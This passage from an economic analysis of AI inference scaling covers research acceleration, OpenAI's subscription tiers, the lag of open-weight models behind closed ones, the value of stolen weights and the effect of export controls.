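A newer finding, if reported accurately, gives more support to acceleration. The educational organisation Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR reportedly would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's estimate, which is several months older and concerns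 progress as a whole.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- The return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
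- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the unknown, x.
- The number of index points gained from better algorithms. Ten times more training compute has been worth about 15 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in the natural logarithms that the model uses. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

The condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so the threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity really rose fourfold over that period, it rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not accelerating by itself, but that the effect is growing and could pass the threshold in the near future.

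Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, if everything else stayed the same. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the calibration was a first draft and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

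The cost of running agents also enters the model because effective AI labour depends on both the quality of the agents and how many a lab can run. Using older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a point on the index raises research effort by 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes on running agents. No lab has published that share, but for a point to raise research effort by 15%, it would have to be at least about half with the higher multiplier and nearly all with the lower one.

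### Limits that cheaper AI would not remove

Even free AI labour might spread slowly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, these figures would fit a process in which coding takes about 36% of the time and the rest goes on work such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. Making coding instantaneous would then raise releases by only 56%. The estimate is rough, since some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or may have been worthless. But it suggests that cheaper tokens alone would have done little to increase releases.

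AI companies face the same obstacle. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that enough computing power and further delegation could lead to a system that designs its own successor. Until then, the company's staff have to understand and approve a growing volume of work.

In the wider economy, the effects have been smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The price of a given level of AI performance fell several-fold in each of those years, so price can hardly have been the main obstacle. More likely, the models could not yet do whole jobs and firms had not reorganised to use them. A system that could replace an employee would remove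 the first obstacle, and cost might then matter more.

AI research has limits of its own. An algorithm that already runs at half its theoretical efficiency can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it. Some algorithmic improvements help only very large training runs, so a lab with brilliant AI researchers but no additional chips might not be able to use their discoveries. Other processes take a fixed amount of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's point that no AI can learn early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows.

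Costly reasoning can speed up deployment where human attention is the bottleneck. An engineer who needs 30 minutes to review each change to a program can approve 16 in an eight-hour day. If an extra $20 of reasoning on each change produced clearer code and better tests, so that a review took ten minutes, the same engineer could approve 48. At $120 an hour for the engineer's time, each review would cost $40 less. The firm would finish three times as much work, even though the lab would run fewer copies on its chips.

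## Who can use frontier capability when it is paid for by the task

The cost of training a better model is paid once and spread over all its users, but long reasoning must be paid for on every task, so richer customers can get better answers from the same model. Ord argued in his essay for Forethought that this would end a period in which rich and poor had used much the same AI.

Ord borrowed a comparison from the artist Andy Warhol, who admired Coca-Cola because the president and a man on the street corner drink the same Coke, and no amount of money buys a better one. For a while, Ord wrote, a dollar a day got everyone the same quality of AI assistance. Then OpenAI began to charge $200 a month instead of $20 for the version that used the most inference. Access to AI was never quite as equal as access to Coke, since many people can't spare $20 a month, but before the $200 plan, wealthy subscribers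 got the same model as other subscribers.

Companies will add more expensive tiers only if enough customers buy them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed out that a tier at ten times the price earns less than the one below it if fewer than a tenth of customers move up. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month, which brings in $20 million. If a fifth as many pay $200, that tier brings in $40 million, and if a fifth of those pay $2,000, the top tier brings in $80 million. If only one in twenty takes each step, the higher tiers bring in $10 million and $5 million, and the company has little reason to offer them.

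### Subscriptions, limits and list prices in late 2026

OpenAI now has more tiers. According to Readit, its personal plans in April 2026 included a free one with advertising and paid ones at $8, $20, $100 and $200 a month. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported the launch of a $500 plan in September. The most expensive plan costs 25 times as much as the $20 one.

Much of what the higher plans offer is additional use. In April, the $100 and $200 plans included the same models, but the $100 plan allowed five times as much use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the $20 plan, and the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much. The $200 plan therefore cost half as much as the $20 plan per unit of Codex use allowed.

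A $20 subscription allows only limited use of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a subscriber at that price can send Astra 5 to 45 messages every five hours in Codex and in Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. The same allowance covers 350 to 3,000 messages to the small model GPT-6 Luna, so one message to Astra uses as much of it as about 70 to Luna. Higher effort can use up the allowance faster, and OpenAI warns that it doesn't always give a better result.

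Astra is available in the ordinary chat window only on the $100 plan and above. Notebookcheck reports a limit of 50 messages a week on that plan and 200 on the $200 plan. OpenAI gives a standard business seat 15 messages a month, shared between Astra and an older model.

For developers who pay by the token, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times the price of GPT-6 Sol. Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so the output of each response costs at most $6.40. Agent runs cost far more because they consist of many responses. One ARC-AGI-3 game at maximum effort cost $320 or $470, depending on the harness, enough to pay for 16 or 23 months of a $20 monthly subscription.

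### Price, rationing and safety

Someone who can't use the best model may lack the money, have to wait for capacity, or want something the company doesn't sell to the public. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether offering more money would help.

Customers can get past many usage limits by paying more. A $20 subscriber who runs out of Astra messages can buy credits or move to a higher plan. Customers can also pay for the fastest mode, but they have to buy a plan that includes it, since buying credits on a cheaper plan doesn't unlock it. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the $500 plan is the only Pro plan with this mode, which uses up the allowance eight times as quickly as normal.

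Under rationing, customers willing to pay still have to wait, because there aren't enough chips for everyone. During Astra's launch, Notebookcheck reported that paying more did not shorten the wait for access. OpenAI gave subscribers extra usage-limit resets to make up for the delay. A staged launch can have causes other than a chip shortage, but OpenAI has said that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity.

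ChatGPT's usage limits fall mainly on costly reasoning. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* reports that OpenAI will give paying users one shared allowance for Chat and Work, which the heaviest users may exhaust sooner. They can still use the quick Instant model without limit.

Safety restrictions apply regardless of what a user pays. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, even from users with a $500 subscription. Open-weight developers sometimes restrict access too. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk.

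These barriers also weaken for different reasons. Price becomes less of a barrier as models become more efficient, and rationing eases when companies install more chips. A safety restriction stops working once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a published model can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

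Ord worried most about capability that never reaches the market. A company might use a million times the usual inference compute on a few important tasks of its own, or its government might want to do the same. When everyone could use the best system for $20, outsiders had a fair idea of what the labs had built. They would know much less about a system that only its developer could afford to run at full strength, so Ord wants governments to ask for more information about internal models.

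### Evidence that access is widening

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling several-fold a year. Open-weight models also limit how long a company can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

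Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that the newer open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

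Other estimates of the lag are longer, especially for tests whose questions are secret. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
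| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that open-weight developers tune their models for known tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. The post speculates that the lag on real work is longer still. But private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, which sometimes serve the models with faults that lower their scores.

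The estimates also disagree about the trend. The LessWrong post found that the lag has grown since January 2025, while AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. All the estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still well behind the strongest closed American models.

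### The same model with a smaller budget

In benchmark comparisons, the tester pays for the tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, and an attempt of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A person with $20 could not have paid for one such attempt, even with full access to the model. We therefore can't infer much about how much of a capability someone can use from a lag of four months, or even of zero.

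At list prices, $20 buys the following numbers of output tokens, excluding any charge for the text the model reads. The last two columns convert those tokens into hours of professional work at Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second.

| Model | Output tokens for $20 | Work at m = 1 | Work at m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 400,000 | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 million | 56 hours | 33 minutes |
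| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.7 million | 160 hours | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.7 million | 463 hours | 4.6 hours |

If a task needs little reasoning, $20 buys more than a working day of the best model's time. At a multiplier of 100, the same $20 buys a few minutes. A company that spends $20 million can buy a million times as much from the same model on the same day.

We can roughly compare this gap with the open-weight lag. Ten times more training compute has added about 15 points on Epoch AI's index. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more inference adds 0.7 times as much, or about 10.5 points. The 8-point gap between open and closed models therefore corresponds to about six times more inference per task. A customer who can spend 100 times as much as another on the same task has an advantage of about 21 points, more than two and a half times that gap.

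The calculation applies only to hard tasks on which more reasoning still helps. A student and a bank will get about the same quality of help with a routine letter. Where scores have levelled off, spending more doesn't help either. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, although it had tokens left. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

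### Open and stolen weights

If running a model costs far more than training it, free weights save the user only a small part of the total cost. Ord concluded that open-weight models would become less important and stolen weights less valuable. He told 80,000 Hours that inference scaling turns open weights into "bring your own compute". In his revised paper, Ord says only that the value falls "somewhat", and makes an exception for people who need high performance on a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain chemical or biological weapons.

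We can check the claim by calculating the share of total compute that free weights save:

share saved = T ÷ (T + I)

T is the compute used to train the model, and I is the compute the user spends running it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP to train and uses about 98 billion FLOP per token. The company and the state in this table run their AI workers around the clock for a year.

| User | Compute for running the model | Share saved |
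|---|---|---|
| Small group, one task of a billion tokens | 9.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 99.999% |
| Company, 100,000 AI workers at m = 1 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 76% |
| Company, 100,000 AI workers at m = 100 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3% |
| State, a million AI workers at m = 100 | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.3% |

Ord's claim fails for the small group. A billion tokens is an enormous amount of reasoning for one task, but at DeepSeek's list price it costs about $3,500. Training the model would cost vastly more, so having the weights saves the group nearly all of that expense. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which many criminal groups could afford. Axios also reports that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government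 (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

Inference scaling may even make model weights more dangerous in the hands of a group that needs only one success. The group can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a single attempt, which lets a weaker model reach the required level. Defenders can also spend more, but they have to protect many systems, while the attacker may need only one.

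The claim is much stronger for the company. At a multiplier of 100, it has to find 97% of the compute itself, and its main problem is getting chips. But it saves more than the compute that went into training. A customer of a closed model pays the developer's profit margin on every token, while many hosts can offer an open-weight model and compete on price. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a million such tasks would cost $12.5 million with Opus 4.5 and $280,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and the true cost of running the open models may differ, but they show that open weights can save more when a company uses a lot of inference. Stolen weights would be less useful, since the company could hardly run a service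 of that size in secret.

By the compute formula, a state with large data centres would gain least from stolen weights. Ord similarly said in the interview, though he wasn't sure, that an actor with enough chips to make much use of stolen weights could have trained its own model. Chips would not be an obstacle, since a million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about seven hours.

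A state with enough chips may still not know how to train a frontier model. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the weights contain their results as well as those of the training run. Stealing the weights could save the state months or years of research and remove any safeguards that the developer enforces on its own servers. The state could also start using the model at once. Even at a multiplier of 100, a million H100s would support about 260,000 AI workers, which would be plenty for weapons research, hacking or work on the next model. The weights may be all that such a state is missing, although expensive inference makes them less valuable to someone without chips.

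### Smaller firms and the owners of chips

In the essay for Forethought, Ord compared AI companies with software companies, which spend a lot to write a program and almost nothing on each further copy. Such industries tend to end up with a few large firms. If most of the cost comes from serving each customer, the business becomes more like making hammers, where the design is a small part of the price and several manufacturers can survive.

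The average cost of a task shows the effect:

average cost = F ÷ q + c

A firm's average cost per task is its training cost divided by the number of tasks it sells, plus the cost of running the model on one task. Suppose training costs $1 billion, a large firm sells a billion tasks, and a small one sells 100 million. If running the model costs 10 cents per task, the large firm's average cost is $1.10 and the small firm's is $10.10, so the small firm cannot compete. If long reasoning raises the running cost to $10, the averages are $11 and $20, and the small firm might survive by serving a specialized market. If it uses an open-weight model and pays nothing for training, its average cost falls to $10 and it can undercut the large firm.

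The example assumes that both firms pay the same to run a model, which is unlikely. A host needs many simultaneous requests to use its chips efficiently, and a small host may not have enough customers. Large buyers can also sign long contracts for chips before others get the chance. A frontier lab still has to pay for increasingly expensive training, so the new firms may mostly be hosts and makers of specialised products.

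Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that more of the profit would then go to hardware companies. Ord thought that sounded right, because several labs have models of similar quality while one main company supplies the most powerful chips. If so, power in the industry would move from the firms with the best models towards those that make or own chips. Frontier labs don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so smaller firms can rent chips from other owners, but they have to outbid the labs for them.

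### Countries with few chips

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give some idea of how unequal the leading developers' resources are, though the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150.0 |
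| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148.2 |

The two Chinese developers came within a few points of the American models about half a year later, using between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute. This is evidence about individual training runs, not about a country's total supply of chips. But it suggests that a chip shortage is less of an obstacle to training a good model than to running it for a whole economy, because efficient methods and distillation can replace much of the training compute, while generating every token still requires a chip.

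Ord expects inference scaling to weaken export controls on chips. Training works best in one large data centre, while inference can be spread over many smaller ones and bought from many providers, which makes it harder for governments to control who uses it. But inference scaling could also strengthen the controls, because when each task needs more compute, a country with a limited supply of chips can do less AI work. With 100,000 H100s, a country could run about 2.6 million AI workers at Davidson's baseline and only 26,000 if each task needed 100 times as much compute. It could still supply its armed forces and research institutes, but not its ordinary businesses. Export controls would then limit broad economic use more than the few uses that worry governments most.

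A country without large data centres can rent AI work from abroad, but its firms will pay roughly the world price, however low local wages are. At 10 tokens a second, an hour of Astra's output costs $1.80. A firm that pays a professional $120 an hour saves money if the multiplier is below about 67, while a firm in a poorer country that pays the same kind of professional $6 an hour saves money only if it is below about 3. If the cost of AI work fell fivefold a year, the firm in the poorer country would break even 1.9 years after the firm in the richer one.

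Renting also makes a country dependent on foreign companies and governments, which can change the model, raise the price or cut off access. AISI notes that the operator of an open-weight model can host it privately, send no data to the developer and keep using the same version indefinitely. Even a few thousand chips would give a small country this independence for its hospitals or tax office, if the work needed little reasoning.
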